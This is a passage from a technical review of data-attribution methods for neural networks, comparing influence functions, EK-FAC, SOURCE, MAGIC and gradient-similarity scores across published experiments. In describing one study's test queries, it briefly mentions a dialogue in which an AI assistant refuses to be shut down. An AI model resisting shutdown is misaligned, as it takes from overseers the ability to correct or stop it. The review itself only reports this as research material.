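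2. For each segment, average the gradient of z and the EK-FAC curvature over its checkpoints.
3. Use the closed form to calculate the effect of training on z within the segment.
4. Carry this effect through each later segment.
5. Add up the results and take the dot product with the query's final gradient.

For a segment with K steps, average learning rate η and average curvature H, SOURCE replaces (I − ηH)^K with the matrix exponential exp(−ηKH). The effect produced within the segment is then

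H⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηKH)) g_z,

up to a factor of 1/N that doesn't affect the ranking. Multiplying by exp(−ηKH) carries an earlier effect through the segment. EK-FAC makes this practical because it already provides the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the curvature, so SOURCE only has to apply the exponential to each eigenvalue.

In the example, we could split the 100 steps into two segments of 50. For document B, each segment produces an effect of 1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.393. The second segment multiplies the effect of the first by e^(−0.5) = 0.607, leaving 0.239. The total is 0.632, compared with an exact value of 0.634. If the model had trained on B only in the first segment, B's final effect would be 0.239. If it had trained on A only in the first segment, A's final effect would be practically zero.

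This separation is useful when developers pretrain a model and then fine-tune it on something else. An ordinary influence function cannot represent the order of the two stages and assumes that the final model is a minimum for both datasets combined. SOURCE can calculate the effect of a pretraining document and carry it through fine-tuning. Bae, Lin and colleagues tested this on image classifiers trained on two datasets in turn, and SOURCE performed strongly against the other methods. It also had the highest LDS for models trained for only three passes through data with 30% of the labels or target values corrupted. In those tests, influence functions did worse than TracIn.

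SOURCE takes about C times as much compute as an EK-FAC influence function, where C is the number of checkpoints. A faster version averages the parameters in each segment before computing anything else, which reduces the factor to the number of segments. On FashionMNIST, its LDS was 0.42, slightly below that of the full version. For models trained with AdamW, SOURCE also accounts for the optimizer's scaling, but then uses only the diagonal of the curvature inside the exponential.

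SOURCE's derivation averages over random selections of batches from a fixed starting point, so it does not measure counterfactual influence in one actual run or require the step at which the model used z. It also treats the gradients and Hessians at different steps as statistically independent. Bae, Lin and colleagues warn that the curvature and gradients may change drastically during the pretraining of a large transformer. Using more segments would help, but it would take more computation, and their largest experiment only fine-tuned GPT-2, which has about 120 million parameters.

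### MAGIC: differentiating the whole run

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the unrolled derivative exactly. One could do this by updating r_t from the first step to the last, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues do in their small experiments. That needs no stored checkpoints, but it requires a vector as large as the model for every training example or group of examples. MAGIC works backwards from the query instead, so it needs only one such vector, u, for each query. For plain gradient descent, the procedure is as follows:

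1. Train the model with a fixed starting point and data order, saving some of the intermediate states.
2. Set u to the query's gradient at the end of training.
3. Go back one step, recovering the parameters and the batch used at that step.
4. Add (η_t/b) u · g_z(θ_t) to the score of each example z in the batch.
5. Replace u with (I − η_t H_t) u, and return to step 3 until reaching the start of the run.

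The result is still a sum of gradient dot products, but with u in place of the query's gradient. In the example with A and B, u is (1, 1) at the last step, (0, 0.99) one step before it and (0, 0.37) 100 steps before it. A document that changes only the first parameter therefore gets a score of zero unless the model was trained on it at the last step.

With Adam, the saved state includes both moments, and u has entries for them too. MAGIC differentiates the whole Adam update, including each example's effect on the second moment. Scores that hold the optimizer state fixed leave out this effect.

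Saving every state would take too much storage, so MAGIC saves a few and recomputes the rest as it works backward through training. For T training steps, this takes about as much computation as T + T log T steps, and storage for about log T states. Ilyas and Engstrom report that one query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For an image classifier, a query took about 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC needs a new backward pass for each query, while the other methods can reuse most of their work, so they need less computation overall when there are many queries. Quirke and colleagues added a version of MAGIC to Bergson whose computation grows linearly with the number of steps, but it needs storage for about √T states.

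Exact derivatives don't guarantee exact predictions of the effect of removing data. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the data, the LDS was 0.96 for the image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned with LoRA. The scores were lower when they removed 20%, because the effect of removing data is not linear.

The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in a document's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. For their language models, they added a constant inside the square root in Adam's update to stop the derivatives from becoming enormous. One can also train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the data used in those steps.

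### Accuracy on GPT-2

Quirke and colleagues repeated Ilyas and Engstrom's GPT-2 experiment with their own implementations. They fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then trained it again 400 times on subsets of the data. They compared the predicted and measured losses on 50 queries:

| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 |
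| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 |

The order matches how much of the training run each method uses. MAGIC uses every step, SOURCE uses a few checkpoints, and EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the final model. TrackStar also compresses its gradients, which probably accounts for some of its lower score. The table has no row for the gradient dot product, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the curvature correction in EK-FAC adds.

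Some of MAGIC's lead comes from the test's design. MAGIC predicts exactly the quantity that Ilyas and Engstrom's fixed-order version of the LDS measures, whereas SOURCE estimates an average over data orders. If each of the 400 models had been trained with fresh random choices, the noise alone would have lowered the scores. Vary and colleagues estimate that in a similar GPT-2 experiment with this noise, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.85.

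This doesn't explain all of the gap. Bae, Lin and colleagues tested methods on FashionMNIST against averages over several retrainings. SOURCE had an LDS of 0.46 with one trained model and 0.53 with ten, while the EK-FAC influence function had 0.30 with one and 0.45 with ten. Both methods therefore made substantial errors even when predicting the average.

The GPT-2 run was also short. Ilyas and Engstrom went through 4,608 training sequences four times, which makes 288 steps at Quirke and colleagues' batch size of 64. The biosecurity experiment described earlier applied MAGIC on a larger scale, to a model with 7 billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned it through LoRA adapters on 130 million tokens, or about 1,000 steps. This shows that MAGIC can handle large models when the run is short and few parameters change, but neither experiment traces anything back to pretraining.

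### Predictions fade over longer runs

Schioppa and colleagues argue that no first-order prediction stays accurate indefinitely as training continues. Such a prediction assumes that a small change in the weight of z changes the final parameters proportionally. But the runs with and without the change may diverge as training continues, even when both use the same batches in the same order. They proved an upper bound on this divergence and found that the actual divergence came close to it in experiments with the language model BERT and an image classifier. Predictions of changes in the parameters and in the loss were accurate only for a limited number of steps.

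Negative curvature can make the runs separate. In one of Schioppa and colleagues' image classifiers, the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about −5. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies an effect in the corresponding direction by 1.05. If the curvature stayed the same for 100 steps, the effect would become about 130 times larger. TracIn can't represent this growth because, at a constant learning rate, its estimate of the parameter change grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but Schioppa and colleagues found faster growth.

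They also show that a familiar objection to influence functions, that the loss is not convex, is weaker than it seems. If the Hessian is invertible, the reweighted loss still has a stationary point near the original one, and the influence function correctly estimates its location. But retraining is not guaranteed to end there.

Wei and colleagues also found that predictions got worse as they trained finished models further, especially for first-order methods, which include the gradient dot product. The example with A and B shows one reason. The dot product gives the right ratio after one step, but that ratio becomes less accurate with each further step, even when the gradients and curvature never change.

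Ilyas and Engstrom's near-perfect scores do not necessarily contradict this, because they chose smooth training procedures, which keep the runs with and without a document close together. They also had the best results when removing little data. If Schioppa and colleagues are right, the same method would probably become less accurate over a long run with ordinary settings. No experiment here tests this on language-model pretraining.

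Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions describe what happens during a limited amount of fine-tuning on a reweighted loss. They used this to correct wrong predictions by taking a few training steps on the examples scored as influential. This correction requires only an estimate of the finished model's sensitivity to those examples, so it works even if the score doesn't reflect their effect during the original training.

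### One run or the distribution of runs

Even if one run is reconstructed perfectly, the influence measured may depend heavily on chance. In the example where the model uses each document once, A has an effect of 0.02 if it comes last and none otherwise. Someone investigating why a deployed model gave a certain answer may want the exact effect in that model's own run. A developer deciding whether to keep A in the next training set does not want this result, since the next run will use a different order.

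Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging exact results for single runs over many random seeds answers the developer's question, but the result for one run can't be recovered from an average. However, each seed requires its own training run, plus a backward pass for every query. If each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training, the passes for ten seeds and one query would alone take as much compute as 30 to 50 training runs.

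Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that even the average leaves out too much. They treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset, and define the influence of z as the difference between the distributions with and without z in the dataset. Researchers can measure this difference by the change in the average output, the change in its variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution's values have to move to match the other's.

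Suppose that four runs with z all end with a loss of 1 on the query, and that four runs without it end with losses of 0, 0, 2 and 2. The average loss is 1 in both cases, so z has no influence by the usual measure. But removing z raises the variance from 0 to 1, so here z makes the result of training predictable. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of losses is also 1, because each value has to move by 1.

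In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, but removing its neighbour changed the distribution of predictions the most, because the predictions then varied much more between training runs. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to select training images whose removal should lower the variance of an output, and retraining without those images did lower it. They have not shown this for language models.

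Their approach could also explain why influence functions have done poorly in leave-one-out tests. Removing one document shifts the distribution very slightly, while individual runs vary a lot. For example, if the loss on q has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs and removing z raises its average by 0.001, it would take about 80,000 runs with z and 80,000 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. A low correlation in a test with a few retrainings is therefore weak evidence against a method. Bae, Lin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. For neural networks, the LDS of every method dropped sharply when they removed only one example. For linear models, where they could compute the exact minimum each time, influence functions had a high LDS even for single examples.

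Some users need a measure of credit rather than a counterfactual. If a scheme paid the owners of the fifty entries on Meitner's birthplace by counterfactual influence, each would get almost nothing, even though the model learned the fact from those entries. Paying by credit avoids this but gives more to the owners of the entries the model happened to use first.

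## Gradient size, token averaging and the choice of loss

A gradient dot product may rank irrelevant documents highly because it lacks a curvature correction, but other parts of the calculation can cause the same failure. An irrelevant document may rank highly because its gradient is large, and a relevant one may rank low because the tokens that state the fact contribute little to its gradient. Influence functions start from the same gradients, so they have these problems too.

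### A few examples at the top of every ranking

The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For a given query, the ranking therefore depends on the length of each document's gradient and its cosine with the query's gradient. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. The encyclopedia entry on Lise Meitner has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query, and a garbled web page has a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.3. The entry scores 0.9 and the web page scores 3. The web page would probably rank highly for many other queries too, because its gradient is long whatever the query.

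Correcting for curvature doesn't stop badly predicted training examples from dominating influence rankings. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) used influence functions that include this correction to find the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, only 2,704 different training images filled the 10,000 top places, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.168. For a small network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were 2,279 images and 0.431.

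A third model classified surnames by language. For the Russian name "Vasyukov", the top training examples were Russian names that the model mistook for Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Jugai". After Barshan and colleagues adjusted the scores for each example's overall effect on the model, the top examples were names like "Gasyukov" and "Tzarakov".

### What the cosine and relative influence measure

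The simplest adjustment is to divide the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the gradient cosine. For a single query, only dividing by the document gradient's length affects the ranking. In the example above, the entry now scores 0.9 and the web page 0.3.

The dot product compares the effects of training steps that use the same learning rate for every document, whereas the cosine compares steps that move the parameters the same distance δ. Moving that distance requires a learning rate of δ/‖g_z‖ for document z, and to first order the step lowers the query's loss by δ‖g_q‖ times the cosine.

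Barshan and colleagues extended this idea to influence functions. Giving z extra weight ε moves the parameters by −εH⁻¹g_z. If they may move at most δ, the largest allowed weight is δ/‖H⁻¹g_z‖, and the query's loss changes in proportion to

g_q · H⁻¹g_z / ‖H⁻¹g_z‖.

This is the θ-relative influence of z. Another version, ℓ-relative influence, limits how much the model's losses may change instead of its parameters. On an example with gradient g, the extra weight changes the loss by −ε g · F⁻¹g_z, where F is the Fisher matrix. Since F is the average of ggᵀ over answers sampled from the model, the average squared change is ε² g_z · F⁻¹g_z. Fixing this average gives the score

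g_q · F⁻¹g_z / √(g_z · F⁻¹g_z).

If we replace H and F with the identity, both versions rank documents exactly as the gradient cosine does. TrackStar corrects its compressed gradients for curvature before taking their cosine. Up to a constant for each query, its formula is the same as that of ℓ-relative influence, with its own matrix in place of F.

With ℓ-relative influence, 8,776 different digits filled the 10,000 top places, and their average probability was 0.938. But the high-loss examples that ordinary influence selects are not necessarily mistakes. For each of 100 test images, Barshan and colleagues retrained the digit model without the top-ranked training image. The test image's loss rose by an average of 0.0106 with ordinary influence and 0.0086 with ℓ-relative influence, a difference within the statistical error. Removing the images chosen by ordinary influence moved the parameters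 about ten times as far and changed the losses on the training set about 13 times as much. Because these images affected much else besides the query, they are useful for finding faulty data but are poor explanations of one particular prediction.

Normalising also discards information about how much a document matters. If one document's gradient has length 10 and another's has length 0.01, the second document needs a weight of 1,000 to move the parameters as far as the first. The cosine compares the documents as if the second had that weight. A document that the model already predicts almost perfectly can therefore have the highest cosine, even if another step on it would change almost nothing. The sum of a group's cosines also doesn't estimate the effect of removing the group, because each cosine assumes a different weight.

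Relative influence is still in use. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined the ℓ-relative version with EK-FAC to find sentences that teach a small language model a grammatical construction they don't contain. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences of this kind from 2.4 million and retrained. Accuracy fell by 3 to 44 percentage points (median about 12) more than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This is good evidence that the scores identify sentences that matter, but Dai and colleagues did not retrain with unnormalised scores, so it is unclear how much the normalisation contributed.

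### Why short fragments rank highly

Normalising can replace one kind of irrelevant result with another. Sindlinger and colleagues normalised their scores to limit the effect of outlier gradients, but 22% of the top ten results for factual queries were then sentences without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments named one of the right entities but stated no fact about it. The researchers attribute this to the normalisation, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short sequence.

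A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose every token's gradient has length 1. Tokens that match the query have the same gradient as the query, and all other tokens have gradients at right angles to it and to one another. A fragment of 4 tokens contains one match, and a full sentence of 40 tokens contains two.

| Score | Fragment | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product, gradients summed over tokens | 1 | 2 |
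| Cosine | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Dot product, gradients averaged over tokens | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The 38 other tokens don't change the sentence's summed dot product, but they make its gradient longer, which lowers its cosine. Averaging over tokens favours the fragment even more, because it divides by the number of tokens, while the cosine divides by the length of the gradient, which grows roughly with the square root of that number. The cosine therefore favours short texts less than an averaged dot product does, but more than a summed one. This explains why Xia and colleagues could use the cosine in LESS to reduce a preference for short answers, while Sindlinger and colleagues found that it favoured short sentences.

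### How cross-entropy weights the tokens

The length of a document's gradient is only part of the problem. The loss also determines how much each token contributes to it. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the cross-entropy loss is −log p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), which compares the correct token with all the others combined. The gradients are

∇(−log p) = −∇p / p

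∇(−log(p/(1 − p))) = −∇p / (p(1 − p)).

The cross-entropy gradient is (1 − p) times the log-odds gradient, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. The two point in the same direction, but cross-entropy gives a token with p = 0.5 a weight of 0.5, which is 50 times the weight of 0.01 it gives a token with p = 0.99. The log-odds gradient with respect to the logits has a length between 1 and √2, however confident the model is.

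This matters most for facts the model has learned well. If "Vienna" has a probability of 0.99, most of the Meitner entry's gradient comes from words the model still predicts poorly, such as the names of her colleagues.

Neither a curvature correction nor the cosine removes this weighting. The correction multiplies every token's gradient by the same matrix, so the factor 1 − p remains. The cosine divides the whole document's gradient by one number, so the tokens keep their relative weights.

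The choice of loss for the query often doesn't change how documents rank. If the answer is a single token, switching to log-odds multiplies every document's score by the same number. When a query combines many examples, weighting them by confidence can be useful. Dai and colleagues wanted to explain the model's weak preferences, so they used a loss that gives less weight to grammatical choices the model already makes confidently.

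### How a document buries its own evidence

The score is linear in the document's gradient, so it is a sum of token scores. Suppose a document has 240 tokens. One of them states the fact and has a score of 1, while the other 239 have random scores around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum of those 239 scores has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so about a third of equally long documents that don't mention the fact would have a higher total. Dividing every total by 240 doesn't help, because it leaves the ranking of these documents unchanged.

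Averaging only the ten highest token scores gives about 0.30 for the document with the fact and 0.21 for one without it. These averages vary by chance by only about 0.02, so the document with the fact almost always ranks first.

Selecting the ten highest-scoring tokens can fail when the loss is cross-entropy. If the model predicts the relevant token with p = 0.99 and the others with p = 0.5, cross-entropy reduces the relevant token's score to 0.01 and the standard deviation of the others' scores to 0.05. The relevant token would then rarely be among the top ten. Selecting the top tokens and changing the loss may therefore work much better together than separately.

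The model's activations at each position carry information about the preceding words as well as the current one, so a token's score is not the effect of deleting that token from the document. For example, a high score at "Vienna" may depend on the name "Meitner" earlier in the sentence.

### Tracing invented facts

Yu and colleagues tested both changes on a benchmark that they call CATT. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of invented facts:

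- In Function Bindings, each fact is a new function that always returns the same new token. The documents are short texts in seven styles, such as tutorials and cheat sheets. The queries use numbers and a phrasing that never appear in these documents, such as "The output of f2(67) is".
- In Rule Routings, each fact is a rule that sends one category of object to the "Cedar" or "Birch" queue depending on one of four properties. A rule might send suitcases with a red strap to Birch. The queries use new nouns and new combinations of properties.

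The main experiments used 50 facts and varied the number of documents that teach each one, up to 50. One version of Function Bindings also added an equal number of distractors. Each is a single line with the same wording as the queries and the right answer token, but about a different function. Distractors average about 12 tokens, while the documents that teach the facts average about 250. The measure was recall at N, where N is the number of documents that teach each fact.

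Most methods did badly with the usual cross-entropy gradients. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from 0.88 to 0.07 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to redundancy, but they kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model saw each document only 4 times instead of 200, which could also have lowered recall.

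Changing the loss and selecting tokens had a dramatic effect on the gradient dot product. For one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact, its recall was 0.01 with the usual score. It rose to 0.30 with only the top ten tokens, to 0.35 with log-odds and to 1.00 with both. The averages over different numbers of documents per fact were:

| Task and method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
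|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function Bindings, dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Function Bindings, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Rule Routings, dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Rule Routings, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

On Function Bindings, the dot product reaches a recall of 0.99 without any curvature correction when it uses log-odds gradients. With the usual gradients, its recall is only 0.07, compared with 0.59 for EK-FAC, which does correct for curvature. EK-FAC probably did better with the usual gradients because it reduced the noise from irrelevant tokens. On Rule Routings, however, EK-FAC stays well ahead even after both changes.

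The token scores support the explanation based on confidence. For one Rule Routings document, the highest cross-entropy scores fell on the names of objects, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds, the highest scores fell on the words for the outcome, and the document rose to 12th.

Yu and colleagues average the loss over a document's tokens, which gives each token in a 12-token distractor about 20 times the weight of a token in a 250-token document. With log-odds and all tokens, recall was 0.05 for the dot product of averaged gradients, 0.44 for the cosine and 0.85 for the dot product of summed gradients. This order matches the simplified case above. Dividing by length therefore caused much of the failure with distractors, and summing over tokens instead fixes most of it.

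TRAK's last factor converts log-odds gradients back to approximate cross-entropy gradients. In the distractor experiments, this factor was about 0.2 for the distractors and below 0.01 for the true sources, which the models had nearly memorised. Applying it to any of the methods reduced recall to 0.02 or less.

The conditions in these experiments favoured log-odds. The models predicted the tokens of the true sources with an average probability above 0.99, so cross-entropy suppressed the gradients from nearly everything they had learned. In pretraining, where a model may see a document once, its predictions are usually less certain and the gain from log-odds could be smaller. The experiments also covered only single-token answers and fine-tuning through LoRA adapters on one task at a time. The best number of tokens to keep varied between tasks, and someone tracing a real model has no list of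 true sources to help choose it. Word matching is also enough to find these documents, since BM25 had an average recall of at least 0.96 on every task.

### Retraining without the selected documents

Yu and colleagues also ran a removal test on FTRACE-TREX, the fact-tracing benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on 1.56 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences. They then chose 50 facts that the model had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest for those facts and retrained with eight random seeds. Models retrained on all the data got 86% of the facts right on average. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy dropped after each removal.

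| Method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | not available |

Log-odds helped every method, and selecting the top ten tokens added almost nothing. But unlike on Function Bindings, log-odds didn't close the gap between the dot product and EK-FAC. EK-FAC with ordinary cross-entropy still caused a larger drop than the dot product with both changes. Curvature helped here, although part of EK-FAC's advantage may come from its damping, a setting that the dot product lacks and that Yu and colleagues tuned on 200 other facts.

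The selected examples did not all contain evidence for the 50 facts. Removing them also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces, by 8 points for the dot product and 14 for EK-FAC with both changes, so some of the examples must have taught the model what kind of answer to give. After subtracting these drops, accuracy on the 50 facts still fell about twice as much for EK-FAC (about 32 points) as for the dot product (about 15). Removing every example that states one of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points.

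### What a changed loss predicts

The ordinary gradient dot product predicts the effect of a cross-entropy training step on the document. A score with log-odds gradients predicts the effect of a step that weights each token by 1/(1 − p), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and 100 at p = 0.99. Developers don't normally train models this way, so the score may greatly overstate the effect of another ordinary step on a well-learned document. In the EK-FAC version, the curvature still comes from cross-entropy, so the score estimates how a model trained with cross-entropy would respond if z's log-odds loss were added to its objective with a small weight.

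Log-odds may still better predict the effect of removing many documents. By the end of training, cross-entropy may give little weight even to the tokens from which the model learned the answer. Removing all the documents that support a fact would make the model uncertain again, so the final cross-entropy gradient understates their combined effect. This could explain why log-odds did better in the removal test, which removed an average of 230 examples per fact.

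A small cross-entropy gradient can correctly reflect the small effect of removing a single document. Log-odds may give each of the fifty entries on Meitner's birthplace a high score, even though removing any one of them would change little. Yu and colleagues always removed thousands of examples at once, so their results don't show that log-odds improves estimates of the leave-one-out effect.

Keeping only the top ten tokens moves the score further from measuring the effect of training on the whole document. The score then estimates the effect of training on those ten tokens alone, which change with the query, and it leaves out the tokens with negative scores. A document that gives Meitner's birthplace as Vienna once and as Berlin many times could therefore get a high positive score, even if training on the whole document would make the model less likely to answer "Vienna".

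## Gradient dot products and curvature-corrected scores compared by experiment

Yu and colleagues found that removing the examples EK-FAC ranked highest hurt a model more than removing those the gradient dot product ranked highest, even after changing the loss for both methods. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, EK-FAC and the gradient cosine did almost equally well. Other comparisons also disagree. They use different tests, and many change more than the curvature correction. A comparison isolates the effect of curvature only if both scores use the same gradients, compression and normalisation.

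### Accuracy as an estimate of the damped response

One way to test a score is to compare it with the PBRF, the finished model's response, which the damped influence function approximates. In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used this test to compare the gradient dot product with EK-FAC and the iterative method LiSSA. The paper was the first to apply influence functions to language models with 810 million parameters or more.

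The researchers took 500 random training examples for each query and found the PBRF by minimising its objective with Adam. They measured the Pearson correlation between the PBRF and each method's scores. Most of the models were small: networks with two hidden layers for regression data, handwritten digits and clothing images, and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 photographs. They also tested a language model with 810 million parameters on five queries, including a sentence about how inflation is measured and a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For this model they could only approximate the PBRF, because they couldn't be sure Adam had reached the minimum.

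On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated about equally well with the PBRF, and both correlated better than the dot product. With several queries, EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA.

This is direct evidence against the claim that damping makes curvature irrelevant in large models. A Pearson correlation doesn't change when every score is multiplied by the same positive constant, so if the damped inverse had been nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, the dot product would have done about as well as EK-FAC. But the evidence comes from one language model and five queries, and the damping was light, at a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue. Because each layer had its own damping, some of EK-FAC's advantage may come from weighting the layers differently rather than from distinguishing directions within them.

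The test favours curvature-corrected scores by design because they approximate the PBRF. It therefore can't show which score better predicts the effect of removing a document. The paper does not establish how well the PBRF describes training.

EK-FAC's highest-ranked texts shared words with the query, while the dot product's had no noticeable relationship to it. With the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC's top texts often had only words in common with the query. For that model, the top 20 texts for the shutdown query contained short phrases from the query but had little to do with its meaning.

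Even EK-FAC's results needed filtering, because texts whose scores came mostly from a few tokens often looked irrelevant. The researchers skipped most of these texts when choosing examples to show. They marked a text as spurious if the square root of the sum of its squared token scores, divided by the sum of their absolute values, was above 2/3. This ratio is 1 if a single token supplies the whole score and 0.32 if ten tokens contribute equally. The researchers do not know whether texts with such concentrated scores are errors or real influences.

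Li and colleagues stopped LiSSA after ten updates, which may explain why they found that it nearly coincides with the dot product rather than outperforming it. The error analysis in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) implies that after J updates, LiSSA's relative error in a direction with scaled eigenvalue λ is (1 − λ)^(J+1). For λ = 0.001, the error is 37% after 1,000 updates and falls below 1% only after about 4,600.

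Zhu and Cangelosi also conclude that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's in large models. Their derivation assumes that EK-FAC's eigenvectors are correct and only its eigenvalues are wrong, which makes the conclusion too favorable to EK-FAC. The two methods' scores correlated about equally well with the PBRF.

### Small models and thousands of retrainings

Retraining gives a fairer comparison because the reference doesn't depend on any formula for influence. Nautiyal's test comes closest to changing only the curvature correction. It used a small transformer with LoRA adapters, trained from scratch with five random seeds, and compressed each layer's gradient to an 8 × 8 matrix. One score was the dot product of these matrices, and the other applied a K-FAC correction to the same matrices. Nautiyal repeated the comparison with LogIX, another attribution library, which can choose its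 compression at random or by principal component analysis (PCA). The values are linear datamodeling scores (LDS).

| Compressed gradients | Dot product | Corrected, default damping | Corrected, tuned damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceprop | 0.586 | not reported | 0.641 |
| LogIX, random | 0.588 | 0.633 | 0.639 |
| LogIX, PCA | 0.579 | 0.593 | 0.629 |

With tuned damping, the correction raised the LDS by about 0.05 in all three rows. The standard deviation between seeds was larger, at 0.07 to 0.08, but every method was scored against the same retrained models, so much of that variation cancels when methods are compared. For the two tuned LogIX scores, Nautiyal calculated a difference of 0.010, with a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.015. If the other comparisons are about as precise, a gain of 0.05 is unlikely to be noise.

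The gain did not carry over to a larger model. On Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, and a sentiment classification dataset, Nautiyal could not distinguish any of the methods, because retraining noise left little to predict. The curvature correction also gave only a small improvement in the Wikipedia experiment by Kreer and colleagues.

Hong and colleagues reduced the noise by using very small models. They trained fully connected networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels. For every setting, they trained 50 models on each of 100 random halves of the data, 5,000 models in all. With 50 models per half, even the high retraining noise that Vary and colleagues estimated for an image classifier would lower a correlation by only about 3%.

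The networks were also small enough to compute the exact Hessian. Hong and colleagues compared it with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a version of the Gauss-Newton matrix that ignores interactions between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. They discarded all directions with eigenvalues below 0.0001 in absolute value instead of using damping, because the same amount of damping would affect each matrix differently.

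More accurate matrices generally gave a higher LDS, in the order just listed. All the methods scored higher with longer training, and the gaps between them narrowed. For a network with eight layers of 16 units, the table shows how much each approximation contributed to the total fall in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC.

| Approximation | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
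| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Dropping interactions between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Exact layer blocks to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The negative value means EK-FAC did slightly better than the exact blocks after ten epochs, which is the only exception to the order in this table.

After ten epochs, most of the fall came from using the Gauss-Newton matrix, although this step accounted for only 3.5% of the numerical error. The way Hong and colleagues measure error may explain the difference. They multiply a gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, and record how far the result is from the original gradient. Suppose the loss curves downwards in one direction, with an eigenvalue of −0.01, and the Gauss-Newton matrix gives +0.01. The result is −1 times the original, and the squared error is 4. If the true eigenvalue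 is 0.01 and K-FAC estimates 0.001, the result is 10 times the original and the squared error is 81. Yet the first mistake makes a helpful document look harmful in that direction, while the second only exaggerates its effect. Downward curvature is more common early in training, when R, the part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out, is large.

Interactions between layers mattered more in deeper networks. Dropping them caused 9% of the fall in LDS at a depth of one, and about 25% at depths of four and eight. Their importance in language models is unclear, because language models have far more layers than these networks but also far more possible outputs, which may weaken the interactions.

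The experiment did not test the identity matrix, which one would expect to do worse than K-FAC because it is a cruder approximation. Sindlinger and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that K-FAC and EK-FAC approximate curvature better than the identity does, but it compares them only with more accurate matrices. The gaps between the tested methods narrow late in training, but this doesn't mean that the identity catches up too. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, the dot product gave the right ranking after one step of training and was wrong by a factor of 100 at convergence. Different estimates of the curvature could therefore agree more closely as training continues while the dot product becomes less accurate.

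### Finding sentences that teach grammar and facts

Sindlinger and colleagues compared the identity, TrackStar and K-FAC on models that they had pretrained themselves, using between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Besides facts, they studied four grammatical phenomena:

- Reflexive pronouns must match the noun they refer to, as in "The boy hurt himself" and not "herself".
- Negative polarity items, such as "anymore", need a negation or a similar word in the sentence.
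- Some quantifiers can follow "there are" and others can't, so "There are few cars" is correct and "There are all cars" is not.
- In questions, "which" must stay next to its noun, as in "Which girls ran?" and not "Which ran girls?" (a wh-island effect).

Each test item was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. As with the facts, an item was kept only if a model trained on all the text got it right and a model trained on filtered text got it wrong. With the largest training set, filtering lowered accuracy on reflexive pronouns from 75% to 50%, the level expected from guessing. Accuracy on quantifiers fell only from 98% to 91%, so few of those pairs qualified.

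The attribution methods then ranked about 5 million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table shows precision at 10, the percentage of the top ten sentences that contained the phenomenon.

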